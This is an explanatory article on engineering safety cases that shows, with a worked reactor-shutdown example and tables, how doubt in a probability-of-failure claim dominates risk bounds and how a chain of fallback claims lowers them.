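# Safety Arguments Built from a Chain of Fallback Claims

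## Safety cases, failure probabilities and confidence

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, medical devices and oil platforms, and in many of these industries a regulator must accept the case before the system may run. Most safety cases defend one main claim, for example that a system will fail dangerously no more than once in a million uses. A fault-tolerant safety argument adds weaker claims to rely on if the main one proves false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, recommended such arguments because claims of extreme safety sometimes prove wrong, however much work has gone into them. Their examples are the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

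### Claims, arguments and evidence

The safety case grew out of the nuclear industry. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces its spread to disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before that, engineers mostly followed an accepted standard and took compliance to mean that the system was safe enough. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, concede that this works well where practice is stable and experience is long. It works less well for fast-moving technology, where they prefer the reasons for safety to be stated explicitly.

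*The SHIP Safety Case Approach* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1995) gives a widely used definition of a safety case. It requires documented evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The setting matters because the same equipment can be safe in one plant and unsafe in another.

*Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, calls for a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, such as that the reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of facts such as test results, calculations and operating records. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

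An imaginary reactor has a shutdown system in which four sensors measure the temperature of the coolant and a small computer compares each reading with a limit. When any two readings exceed the limit, the computer cuts the power to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods then drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, an event engineers call a trip.

The top claim in this system's safety case might be that the system fails to trip the reactor no more than once in every million times a trip is needed. That is too broad to check directly, so the engineers break it into smaller claims: the sensors read accurately and quickly enough, the software applies the two-reading rule correctly, and broken components rarely block the signal. Each smaller claim needs its own support and then serves as evidence for the claim above it.

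The arguments can be of different types. For the software, the engineers might offer a deterministic argument, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. For the hardware, they would offer a probabilistic argument that combines the known failure rates of components into an overall rate. They might add a qualitative argument that qualified staff wrote the code under a recognised quality standard, which is only indirectly linked to safety. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones, other things being equal.

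When the types are combined in Bishop and Bloomfield's scheme, a proof that a subsystem has no design faults enters the overall calculation as a failure rate of zero. That is right if the proof is good, but the proof rests on assumptions, for instance that the specification covers everything that can happen in the plant, and the zero does not reflect any doubt about them. To account for that doubt, the scheme lets an engineer assign an assumption a probability of failure and carry that figure up to the main claim.

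Hawkins observes that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. He wants engineers to separate risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument deals with the hazards themselves, such as an overheating core. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument, for example that the people who proved the code correct were competent and used sound tools.

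Hawkins recalls the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found it "riddled with errors" and judged that a carefully prepared case would have prevented the loss. A regulator therefore learns little from the existence of a safety case until someone has assessed how likely its claims are to be true.

### Chance in the system and doubt about the system

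The top claim about the shutdown system contains a probability. The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that a system fails dangerously the next time it is needed. For the shutdown system, a demand occurs when the coolant overheats and the reactor must trip. For aircraft, engineers similarly use the probability of failure per flight or per mission.

Only dangerous failures count towards the pfd. If two faulty sensors trip a healthy reactor, the owner loses some electricity sales, but the system has failed in the safe direction.

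In Bishop and Bloomfield's failure model, software failures have a probability because the inputs vary. The faults stay where they are, and a program in a given state, with a given input, does the same thing every time. Suppose the shutdown computer mishandles one combination of events, a very fast rise in temperature while a technician has one sensor out for calibration. It fails whenever that combination occurs and at no other time. If one demand in 10,000 brings the combination, the pfd is 10⁻⁴.

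The same computer would have roughly twice the probability of failure on demand (pfd) in a plant where technicians spend twice as long on calibration, even with the same code. This is why the definition of a safety case ties safety to a particular application and environment.

Aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin word for a dice player, is uncertainty about which demand will come next, and so about whether the system will handle it. It would remain even if we knew the pfd exactly. Suppose a shutdown system is known to have a pfd of one in a million, and its plant makes ten demands on it a year for forty years. If the demands are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in those 400 demands is about one in 2,500.

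Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about what the pfd is. Bishop and colleagues describe the real pfd as a specific but unknown number between 0 and 1. In the example with the calibration fault, it is 10⁻⁴. The engineers don't know about the fault and claim 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of 100. This error is not random, because the fault is in the code whether or not a demand ever triggers it.

The difference matters in practice when there are many copies of a system. Suppose a thousand plants use the shutdown computer in the same way. Chance variation between individual demands will tend to average out, so the total number of failures will be fairly close to the number expected from the pfd. The doubt does not average out, because if a design fault makes the claim false, it is false in all thousand plants at once. However, review can reduce the doubt but not the role of chance, since a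 reviewer might find the calibration fault.

### What it means to be 90 per cent confident

Confidence in a claim is the probability that the claim is true, given what the assessor knows. Doubt is one minus the confidence, so 90 per cent confidence leaves 10 per cent doubt.

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the pfd is at most one in a million has therefore made a statement with two probabilities in it:

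P(pfd ≤ 10⁻⁶) = 0.9

The 10⁻⁶ describes the behaviour of the shutdown system over many demands. The 0.9 describes the state of the assessor's knowledge about the system.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the second number with a hypothetical case in which 90 per cent of new, properly certified airliner models have a probability of accident of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10 per cent are much worse. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model cannot tell which group it belongs to. Similarly, one can imagine ten designs of shutdown system, each with a safety case as good as this one. Nine of them have a pfd of one in a million or less. The tenth has a higher pfd, and a reader cannot tell from the assessor's statement how much higher.

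The main difference between claiming 90 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than one in a million and simply asserting that it is one in a million is that the first leaves a 10 per cent chance of a higher pfd. Readers can easily miss this when a report quotes only the bound. If the bound is wrong, the pfd might be two in a million, which would hardly matter, or it might be one in two. If the assessor can rule nothing out, the system might even fail on every demand, so the 10 per cent doubt alone leaves a worst-case chance of failure at the next demand of about one in ten.

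Even if the shutdown system handled 100,000 simulated demands without a failure, this would not settle whether it meets the claimed bound, because a system with a pfd ten times that bound would pass the same test more than one time in three. Bishop and colleagues note that for the most demanding requirements in aviation, nuclear power and other fields, observation before deployment cannot supply enough assurance. The rest has to come from the thoroughness of the design and the checking, and it is much less obvious how to turn thoroughness into a probability.

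It is not obvious whether extra assurance work should justify a stronger claim or greater confidence in the same claim. For the shutdown system, a second independent review of the code could let the assessor claim a failure probability below one in ten million, still with 90 per cent confidence. Or it could leave the bound at one in a million and raise the confidence to 95 per cent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) sets out both possibilities and uses the second, treating assurance as raising the probability that the software has no faults.

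Everyday regulatory language tends not to put a number on confidence. ONR describes claims as assertions shown to be "verifiably true with appropriate confidence", but does not put a figure on "appropriate". The same guide does ask those writing a safety case to identify significant optimism, uncertainty and weakness in it, so the doubt should appear at least in words.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, hold that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement. They would assess how well the evidence and argument support the claim, what objections people have raised and answered, and what doubts remain. Their example of a remaining doubt is that a system designed to tolerate two faults might encounter more. They allow a probability on the top claim only if the argument has already passed a test of logical soundness. This seems a reasonable precaution,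 since a precise percentage is of little use when the argument behind it is bad. Still, anyone who wants to know how much the remaining doubts add to the risk will need at least a rough number for them.

### Layers of a system and layers of an argument

Reactor designers normally use more than one means of protection. A reactor may back up its control rods with a second shutdown system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the core, and it stands inside a containment building. Engineers call this defence in depth. The layers are physical, and each is there to act if the one before it fails. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a one-out-of-two system, in which either of two channels is enough to keep the plant safe. How reliable each channel must be then follows from how reliable the plant needs the pair to be.

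An argument can also have layers, but they consist of claims. A second shutdown system lowers the chance that an overheating reactor fails to shut down. A second claim about the first system can change how much risk a regulator has reason to expect, given the available knowledge, but it doesn't change the plant or the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd).

The two sorts of layering can partly replace one another. Bishop and Bloomfield describe a "duality" in which diverse systems need only one argument each, but a single system needs diverse arguments. In one of their examples, the safety case for a boiler controller relied on a formal model. No independent argument covered the possibility that the model's assumptions were wrong, so they concluded that the boiler should ideally have a separate safety system. Another example, a nuclear pressure vessel, had layers of both sorts.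 The plant had two protections, periodic inspections for cracks and instruments that monitored for leaks, and the safety case included a separate argument based on the service record of similar vessels.

That service record is an argument leg, one of several separate lines of argument and evidence for the same claim. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, recommend independent legs so that the claim still has support if one of them is flawed. For the shutdown system, one leg could be the proof of the code and another the computer's record in other plants, both supporting the bound of one in a million.

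Confusingly, the same paper uses "layered safety case" for a hierarchy, with a case for the whole plant at the top and cases for its subsystems below. The top claim in such a hierarchy depends on the claims underneath, so a false claim about the sensors undermines the claim about the plant.

A fallback claim is a weaker claim about the same system, with a higher bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). It is meant to hold even if the stronger claim before it is false, so it must rest on facts that would still be true in that case.

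The strongest claim in such an argument is the primary claim, which forms a chain with its fallback claims, in order of rising bounds. Strigini calls the fallback claims "backup claims" and remarks that safety analyses often already contain unused material for them. That material would be superfluous if the primary claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right. A fallback claim need not be very ambitious to help. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) report in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the bound on risk during a system's early operation.

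For the shutdown system, the primary claim is a pfd of at most one in a million, and it rests largely on the proof that the code meets its specification. The fallback claim could be a pfd of at most one in a thousand. Its evidence might be 5,000 simulated demands, drawn at random from the conditions the testers expect in the plant, all of which the system handled without failure. If the specification left out what should happen during calibration, the proof would not help for demands made during calibration. The test results would still be valid evidence, provided that the testers had not taken their list of conditions from the same specification.

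## Why doubt dominates a single confident claim

Suppose the engineers leave out the fallback claim and present only the primary one, with 90 per cent confidence that the shutdown system's pfd is at most one in a million. The regulator needs to know how likely the system is to fail the next time the coolant overheats. Bishop and colleagues calculate an upper limit on that probability from the claimed bound, the confidence in it, and the highest pfd the assessor thinks possible if the claim is false. This last number, the outer bound, is 1 if the assessor can rule nothing out.

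### The two-term bound

If the assessor knew the pfd, the chance of failure at the next demand would be the pfd. She doesn't know it, so she has to calculate the expected pfd by averaging over all the values it might have, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is. To do this exactly, she would need a probability for every possible value, but *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that experts find it hard to supply even one or two points of such a distribution.

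The shutdown system's assessor has supplied one point on the distribution, with 90 per cent of the probability at or below 10⁻⁶ and 10 per cent above it. Many distributions fit that statement. The least favourable one puts all of the 90 per cent at exactly 10⁻⁶ and all of the 10 per cent at the outer bound. Any other distribution that fits has some of the probability at lower values, so its average is lower.

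Write q₁ for the claimed bound, p₁ for the confidence in it and u for the outer bound. Then:

P(failure at the next demand) ≤ p₁q₁ + (1 − p₁)u

The first term is confidence times the claimed bound, and the second is doubt times the outer bound. If the assessor's confidence is higher than p₁, the right-hand side is too high, so it is safe to use a minimum figure for confidence. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used a formula of the same form to examine the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider.

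The bound is a worst-case expected value. It averages over what the assessor doesn't know, using the least favourable distribution that fits her statement. The actual pfd could be well above or well below it. For a claim of 10⁻⁶ with 90 per cent confidence, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2023) puts the risk per mission between about 0 and about 0.1. The 0.1 is the upper end of that range, not a forecast that one new system in ten will fail at its first demand.

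The bound also applies to only one demand, and in 2011 Bishop and colleagues warned against using it to calculate the chance of surviving many. Suppose the shutdown system will face 400 demands in its life. The one-in-ten doubt is about the system's design, which is the same for every demand. If the claim is true, the system will almost certainly handle all 400, so its chance of survival is close to 90 per cent even if a false claim means failure at the first demand. Treating each demand as a separate one-in-ten risk would wrongly give it practically no chance of surviving them all.

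*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, shows that after a number of miles without a fatality, the least favourable starting beliefs for the expected fatality rate differ from the least favourable ones for confidence in a given bound. An assessor therefore has to work out the worst case separately for each quantity of interest.

### What the numbers look like

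With an outer bound of 1, the shutdown system's claim gives:

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

Bishop and colleagues use the same figures for the first flight of a new aircraft type. The bound is about 100,000 times the claimed 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

Their other example is much more favourable. The claim is 10⁻⁹, the confidence is 99 per cent, and the assessor is sure that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ even if the claim is false:

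0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is still about 10,000 times the claim.

People who distrust probabilities about beliefs may prefer to think in frequencies. In Strigini's hypothetical example, a tenth of new airliner models are bad, with a 10⁻² probability of an accident per flight, and the rest have a probability of 10⁻⁷ or less. If 1,000 new models each made one flight, the 100 bad ones would have one accident on average, and the 900 good ones would have fewer than 0.0001 between them. A passenger who picks a new model at random therefore faces a risk of about one in a thousand.

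The next table starts from the claim of 10⁻⁹ and changes one number at a time.

| Claimed bound | Confidence | Outer bound | Bound on failure at the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 1.0010 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0010 × 10⁻⁶ |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger lowers the overall bound by about one part in ten thousand. Cutting either the doubt or the outer bound by a factor of ten lowers the overall bound almost tenfold. Bishop and colleagues say a stronger claim helps "only in the long run", once the system has built up a record of safe operation.

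At this stage, the second code review for the shutdown system is therefore more useful for raising confidence in the existing claim than for supporting a claim of a lower failure probability. If the engineers use it to claim 10⁻⁷ at 90 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the chance of failure at the next demand is still about 0.1. If they keep the claim at 10⁻⁶ and raise their confidence to 95 per cent, the bound falls to about 0.05.

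Even a belief that the system may be perfect makes little difference at this stage. In one of the 2011 paper's examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005, which gives a bound of 0.010495. If the expert also gives a 90 per cent probability to the software having no faults at all, the bound falls only to 0.010045. The 1 per cent of doubt accounts for nearly all of both figures.

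With an outer bound of 1, doubt dominates roughly when it exceeds the claimed bound. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most one time in ten has a doubt of only 0.01, so most of their overall bound of about 0.11 comes from the claim. For claims of one in a million or less, doubt will nearly always dominate.

### How much confidence a target needs

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a plant's safety case needs the expected pfd of the shutdown system to be no more than 10⁻³, and the engineers can argue for a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out how confident they must be if the outer bound is 1. Writing x for the doubt and y for the claimed bound, they need:

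x + y − xy ≤ 10⁻³

If y is 10⁻⁴, the doubt x can be at most about 0.0009, so the engineers must be at least about 99.91 per cent confident in a claim ten times stronger than the one they need.

An even stronger claim would hardly reduce the confidence required. To meet a target of 10⁻³, the engineers would still have to be 99.9 per cent confident if they claimed that the system never fails, and they would have to be certain if they claimed exactly 10⁻³. The doubt can therefore never exceed the target, however strong the claim. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the confidence must be above 99.999 per cent, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would ever express that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

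A lower outer bound makes the requirement easier to meet, because the doubt can be as large as the target divided by the outer bound. If the engineers could rule out any pfd above 10⁻², a target of 10⁻⁵ would need about 99.9 per cent confidence. That is still high, but an expert might credibly claim it.

### Safety integrity levels

Industry often states safety claims as levels instead of exact probabilities. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that faces less than one demand a year on average, SIL 1 covers an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹, and each higher level lowers that range by a factor of ten, down to 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the levels also determine how much work the engineers must do.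 A SIL 3 function must meet stricter requirements for hardware, software and working practices than a SIL 1 function.

The claim "the pfd is in the SIL 2 band" is easily confused with "we did the work for SIL 2". Bloomfield and colleagues hold that the claim about the pfd needs a confidence attached, and they define confidence in SIL 2 as the probability that the pfd is below 10⁻², the upper limit of the band.

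They first looked at a less extreme case than the two-term bound. They assumed that an assessor's beliefs about the pfd follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale it has a long tail to the right, because the pfd can't fall below zero but can be far higher than the assessor expects. This tail pulls the average above the most likely value. In their example the most likely pfd is 0.003, well inside SIL 2. But if the assessor is only about 67 per cent confident that the system is SIL 2 or better, the average pfd is 0.01, on the border with SIL 1. If the assessor is any less confident, the average falls in SIL 1.

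Bloomfield and colleagues tested whether experts think in this lopsided way by asking 12 European specialists to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. The experts heard a short presentation and could then individually ask for more information. They all saw the answers the others had received, then discussed their judgements. Three remained doubters and gave the system a very high failure rate. The group was about 90 per cent confident in SIL 2 or better, but the resulting pfd was 0.01, again on the border with SIL 1. Bloomfield and colleagues use this small exercise on one system only to argue that the lopsided distribution is plausible.

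The two-term bound is even stricter. With 90 per cent confidence in SIL 2 and an outer bound of 1, the expected pfd could be as high as 0.109, which is too high even for SIL 1. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a SIL 2 rating needs at least 99 per cent confidence under this conservative approach.

They found that IEC 61508 did not explicitly address the confidence a SIL needs, although it asked for 70 per cent confidence in some of the hardware data. Lundteigen describes a route through the standard that goes further, in which engineers take failure rates from field experience and include the uncertainty in those rates in the pfd, for example by quoting a value that they are 90 per cent confident the pfd does not exceed. The calculated pfd then rises with the uncertainty. This accounts for doubt about the failure rates but not for a missing line in a specification, and a hardware or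 software upgrade can make the field data invalid.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend claiming less than the evidence seems to show. If a system looks most likely to be SIL 3, its owners can make a better case by claiming SIL 2 with high confidence. Where the argument relies mainly on compliance with a development process and expert judgement, they suggest claiming at least two levels below the most likely one.

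### Proving a strong claim and asserting a weaker one

Safety assessors have long used an informal version of this discount. Bishop and colleagues recall the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system originally had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. A review of the wider plant found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system that could support a stronger claim. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 10⁻⁴ made 10⁻³ conservative enough to treat as the true figure.

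A plant's safety case depends on many subsystems, and it is very hard to carry a separate confidence for each one through the whole calculation. A single, safely pessimistic figure from each subsystem team is attractive because the plant's engineers can use it directly.

In their 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues try to give this habit a formal basis. Their example is an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and concludes that it is reasonable to be certain the pfd is below 10⁻³. This doesn't strictly follow, since the 1 per cent of doubt may include pfds well above 10⁻³. They argue that the assessor can instead treat the two-term bound as if it were the true pfd when working out the chance of failure at the next demand.

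For the assessor's own numbers, with an outer bound of 1, that gives:

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

So the example fails its own test by a factor of ten. The assessor can use one in a hundred, but not one in a thousand. Retreating from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ gives up a factor of 100, but the size of the retreat hardly matters if the weaker figure is still smaller than the doubt, as 0.001 is smaller than 0.01.

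The assessor could fix the example in two ways. She could raise the confidence in 10⁻⁵ from 99 to just over 99.9 per cent, or keep it at 99 per cent and show that the pfd is below about 0.099 even if the claim is false. The second looks much easier, since it only requires the system to work about nine times out of ten.

In 2011 Bishop and colleagues themselves judged the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone, and they expected it to become useful only after some failure-free operation. That is fair if the aim is to find a figure for a wider safety case. But the bound is still useful before operation for checking whether a claim of extreme safety gives a regulator much information about the first few demands.

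### Is an outer bound of 1 absurd?

The outer bound of 1 applies when an assessor has stated only a claim and a confidence in it. Engineers who have watched the shutdown system trip correctly in hundreds of tests will find this bound absurd, and they are right that even one success rules out a pfd of 1. But they are then using the tests as part of the argument, so they should state what pfd the tests rule out and with what confidence.

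*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers a similar complaint about conservative Bayesian inference, a method that updates the least favourable beliefs consistent with what an assessor can justify. According to the paper, the result can only be as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow. A very pessimistic result means that the evidence is too weak to rule it out.

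Bloomfield and colleagues accept that an assessor could use a lower outer bound, for example by being sure that the claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, but they call such models "harder to defend". For the shutdown system, this would mean an outer bound of 10⁻⁴, and the chance of failure at the next demand would fall from about one in ten to about one in 90,000. Because this one assumption would lower that chance more than 9,000-fold, it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the claim itself.

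The proof of the shutdown code can't support that assumption, because the outer bound matters only if the claim based on the proof is false. Tests could help. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 test demands without a failure support a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99 per cent confidence, provided the tests match real use and the testers would notice every failure. If the engineers could treat 10⁻³ as certain, the two-term bound would be about one in 10,000. But the remaining 1 per cent of doubt needs a bound as well, which is one reason to prefer a sequence of fallback claims to a single outer bound.

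The equipment and people around the system are another source of support. A software failure in an aircraft need not cause an accident if the crew can take over, so the probability of an accident may be well below 1 even when the software fails every time. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, argues for higher safety claims partly on the basis of such external mitigation. Bishop (2016), in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, thinks the software's initial failure rate makes little difference to long-term safety if the overall system has some fallback, there are relatively few dangerous faults, and engineers have a good chance of fixing each fault once they find it. On the first flight, nobody has yet had the chance to find and fix anything, so only the fallback can lower the outer bound.

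The record of past claims might also justify a lower figure. Bishop and colleagues have the impression that when a carefully demonstrated claim proves false, it is usually not very dangerously false. To get data on this, they want companies and regulators to study how often past claims were wrong and by how much.

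## How a chain of fallback claims bounds the risk

If the shutdown system's primary claim is false, a fallback claim lets the assessor assume something less pessimistic than failure on every demand. The fallback claim may also be false, so she may want to add another. Each extra claim adds a term to the two-term bound but usually makes the total much lower.

### Where the proposal comes from

Before anyone proposed a chain of claims, safety engineers were already adding arguments in case the first one was wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two British examples, a Ministry of Defence standard from 1997 and a Civil Aviation Authority document on air traffic software from 2001. Both called for a second, different line of argument, or leg, because a single leg leaves room for doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "argument fault-tolerance", by analogy with computers that keep working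 when a component fails. They object that the approach came with no guidance on how much the second leg helps.

If the shutdown system's real probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁵, a claim that it is at most 10⁻⁶ is false, no matter how many argument legs support it. A fallback claim of at most 10⁻³ would still be true.

By June 2023, Bishop and colleagues were recommending "backup" sub-arguments, which make more modest claims with higher confidence, in slides for Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, a group that studies dependable computing. Their 2024 position paper describes a sequence of fallback claims with rising bounds, each with a probability of being true if the one before it is false. They call such arguments "fault-tolerant" and compare them to layers of defence in a system, which reduce the risk from claiming too much for the first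 layer. The two-page paper gives the calculation for a single claim.

Strigini returned to the working group in June 2025 with an example. Someone who claims 10⁻⁷ might be able to add that, even if this were wrong, other facts would support 10⁻⁴. He said that he and his co-workers had results for any number of such claims. That September, Bishop and colleagues presented their paper on inevitable doubt at a workshop in Stockholm.

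The 2025 slides do not include a formula for the chain, but one for the first demand follows from the two-term bound in a few steps.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the engineers use the second code review to strengthen the shutdown system's primary claim to 10⁻⁷, with 90 per cent confidence. They then add two fallback claims:

- The pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. The evidence is tens of thousands of simulated demands, all of which the system handled.
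- The pfd is at most 10⁻². The evidence is several hundred trials on the installed equipment, in which technicians heated the real sensors.

The assessor is 99 per cent confident that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴ and 99.9 per cent confident that it is no higher than 10⁻². These are cumulative confidences. The 99 per cent includes the 90 per cent chance that the primary claim is true, since a system with a pfd below 10⁻⁷ also has a pfd below 10⁻⁴. She can rule nothing out if all three claims are false, so the outer bound is 1. (All these confidences are made up for illustration.)

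Her statements divide the possible values of the pfd into four ranges. Bishop and colleagues derived the two-term bound by moving all the probability in each range to the top of that range, and the same step works here.

| Range of the pfd | Probability | Worst value in the range | Probability × worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00000009 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.000009 |
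| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 0.009 | 10⁻² | 0.00009 |
| Above 10⁻² | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to about 0.0011. The primary claim alone would give about 0.1, so the two fallback claims lower the bound by a factor of about 90. The assessor can't lower the bound further without saying more, because the distribution in the table fits everything she has said so far.

For a chain of n claims, write q₁ to qₙ for the bounds, p₁ to pₙ for the cumulative confidences and qₙ₊₁ for the outer bound. After some rearrangement, the sum in the table becomes:

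B = q₁ + (1 − p₁)(q₂ − q₁) + (1 − p₂)(q₃ − q₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)(qₙ₊₁ − qₙ)

The calculation starts from the primary claim's bound, which the assessor has to accept even if the claim is true. If the claim is false, she has to move up to the next bound, so the second term is the doubt about the primary claim times the gap between the two bounds. Each later term is likewise a doubt times the gap to the next bound. For the shutdown system:

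10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁷) + 0.01 × (10⁻² − 10⁻⁴) + 0.001 × (1 − 10⁻²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

With only one claim, this reduces to the two-term bound. If the primary claim were certain, every term after the first would be zero, so the fallback claims would not affect the bound.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* deals with a more general problem, in which the assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of ranges and then watches the system handle demands. If she has seen no demands and asks only about the next one, the worst case is the chain bound. The paper also finds that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the ranges narrow. A longer chain can therefore bring the bound closer to the expected pfd she would calculate if she could state her beliefs in full.

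### The order of the claims and the value of each one

Each fallback claim in a chain must have a higher bound than the claim before it. If a primary claim that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁷ were false, a fallback claim of 10⁻⁸ would not help, because it would be false too.

Cumulative confidence can't fall along the chain, because a weaker claim is true whenever a stronger one is. It is easy to break this rule when different teams assess different claims. The software team might be 90 per cent confident in 10⁻⁷ on the basis of the proof, while the test team is only 80 per cent confident in 10⁻⁴ on the basis of the simulated demands. An assessor who accepts the software team's figure must be at least 90 per cent confident in 10⁻⁴. The test team's 80 per cent is based only on the tests, so it can't be used directly in the formula.

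If the cumulative confidence stays the same from one claim to the next, the second claim is worthless. The assessor would be saying that it is certain to be false if the first one is. More generally, if the engineers drop claim k from the chain, the probability that was at its bound moves up to the next bound, and B rises by:

(pₖ − pₖ₋₁)(qₖ₊₁ − qₖ)

A claim's value is therefore the confidence it adds multiplied by the gap between its bound and the next one. For the primary claim, p₀ is zero.

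| Claims in the chain | Bound on failure at the next demand |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁷ only | 1.0 × 10⁻¹ |

For the first demand, dropping the primary claim changes the bound the least, even though that claim took the most work to support. Dropping the modest claim of 10⁻² makes the bound about nine times worse. The primary claim becomes more important once the system has a long record of safe operation.

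In the table, dropping either fallback claim alone worsens the result by less than 0.01, but dropping both worsens it by almost 0.1, because each claim covers part of the gap left by removing the other. An engineer who tests the claims one at a time could wrongly conclude that the whole chain contributes little.

Even a very weak fourth claim would lower the bound. Suppose the assessor is 99.99 per cent confident that the system works at least nine times in ten, perhaps because operators have seen it trip the reactor correctly during every planned shutdown. Adding this claim of 10⁻¹ to the end of the chain reduces the bound from 1.1 × 10⁻³ to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. If she were certain of the claim, 10⁻¹ would become the outer bound and the result would be 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, but Bloomfield and colleagues thought an outer bound below 1 was hard to defend. A fallback claim held with slightly less than full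 confidence gives most of the same benefit without requiring certainty.

### Two ways to state the confidence

In the 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues give each fallback claim the probability that it is true if the previous one is false. This is its conditional confidence, cₖ. The confidences in Strigini's 2025 slides rise along the chain and are cumulative. The rules of probability connect the two:

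pₖ = pₖ₋₁ + (1 − pₖ₋₁)cₖ

The pfd is within the bound of claim k either because the previous claim is true, or because that claim is false and claim k is true. In terms of doubt, the same relation is simpler:

1 − pₖ = (1 − pₖ₋₁)(1 − cₖ)

Each new claim multiplies the remaining doubt by its own conditional doubt. In the shutdown system's chain, every claim has a conditional confidence of 90 per cent, so the doubt falls from 0.1 after the primary claim to 0.01 and then to 0.001. The primary claim's conditional and cumulative confidence are the same because no claim comes before it.

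A statement such as "we are 99 per cent confident in the fallback claim" is ambiguous. Suppose the chain has only two claims, a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, held with 90 per cent confidence, and a fallback of 10⁻⁴. If the 99 per cent is cumulative, the doubt remaining after both claims is 0.01, and the chance of failure at the next demand is at most about one in a hundred. If it is conditional on the first claim being false, the doubt is 0.001 and the bound is about one in a thousand. If a safety case doesn't specify which kind of confidence is meant, readers could get bounds that differ by a factor of ten.

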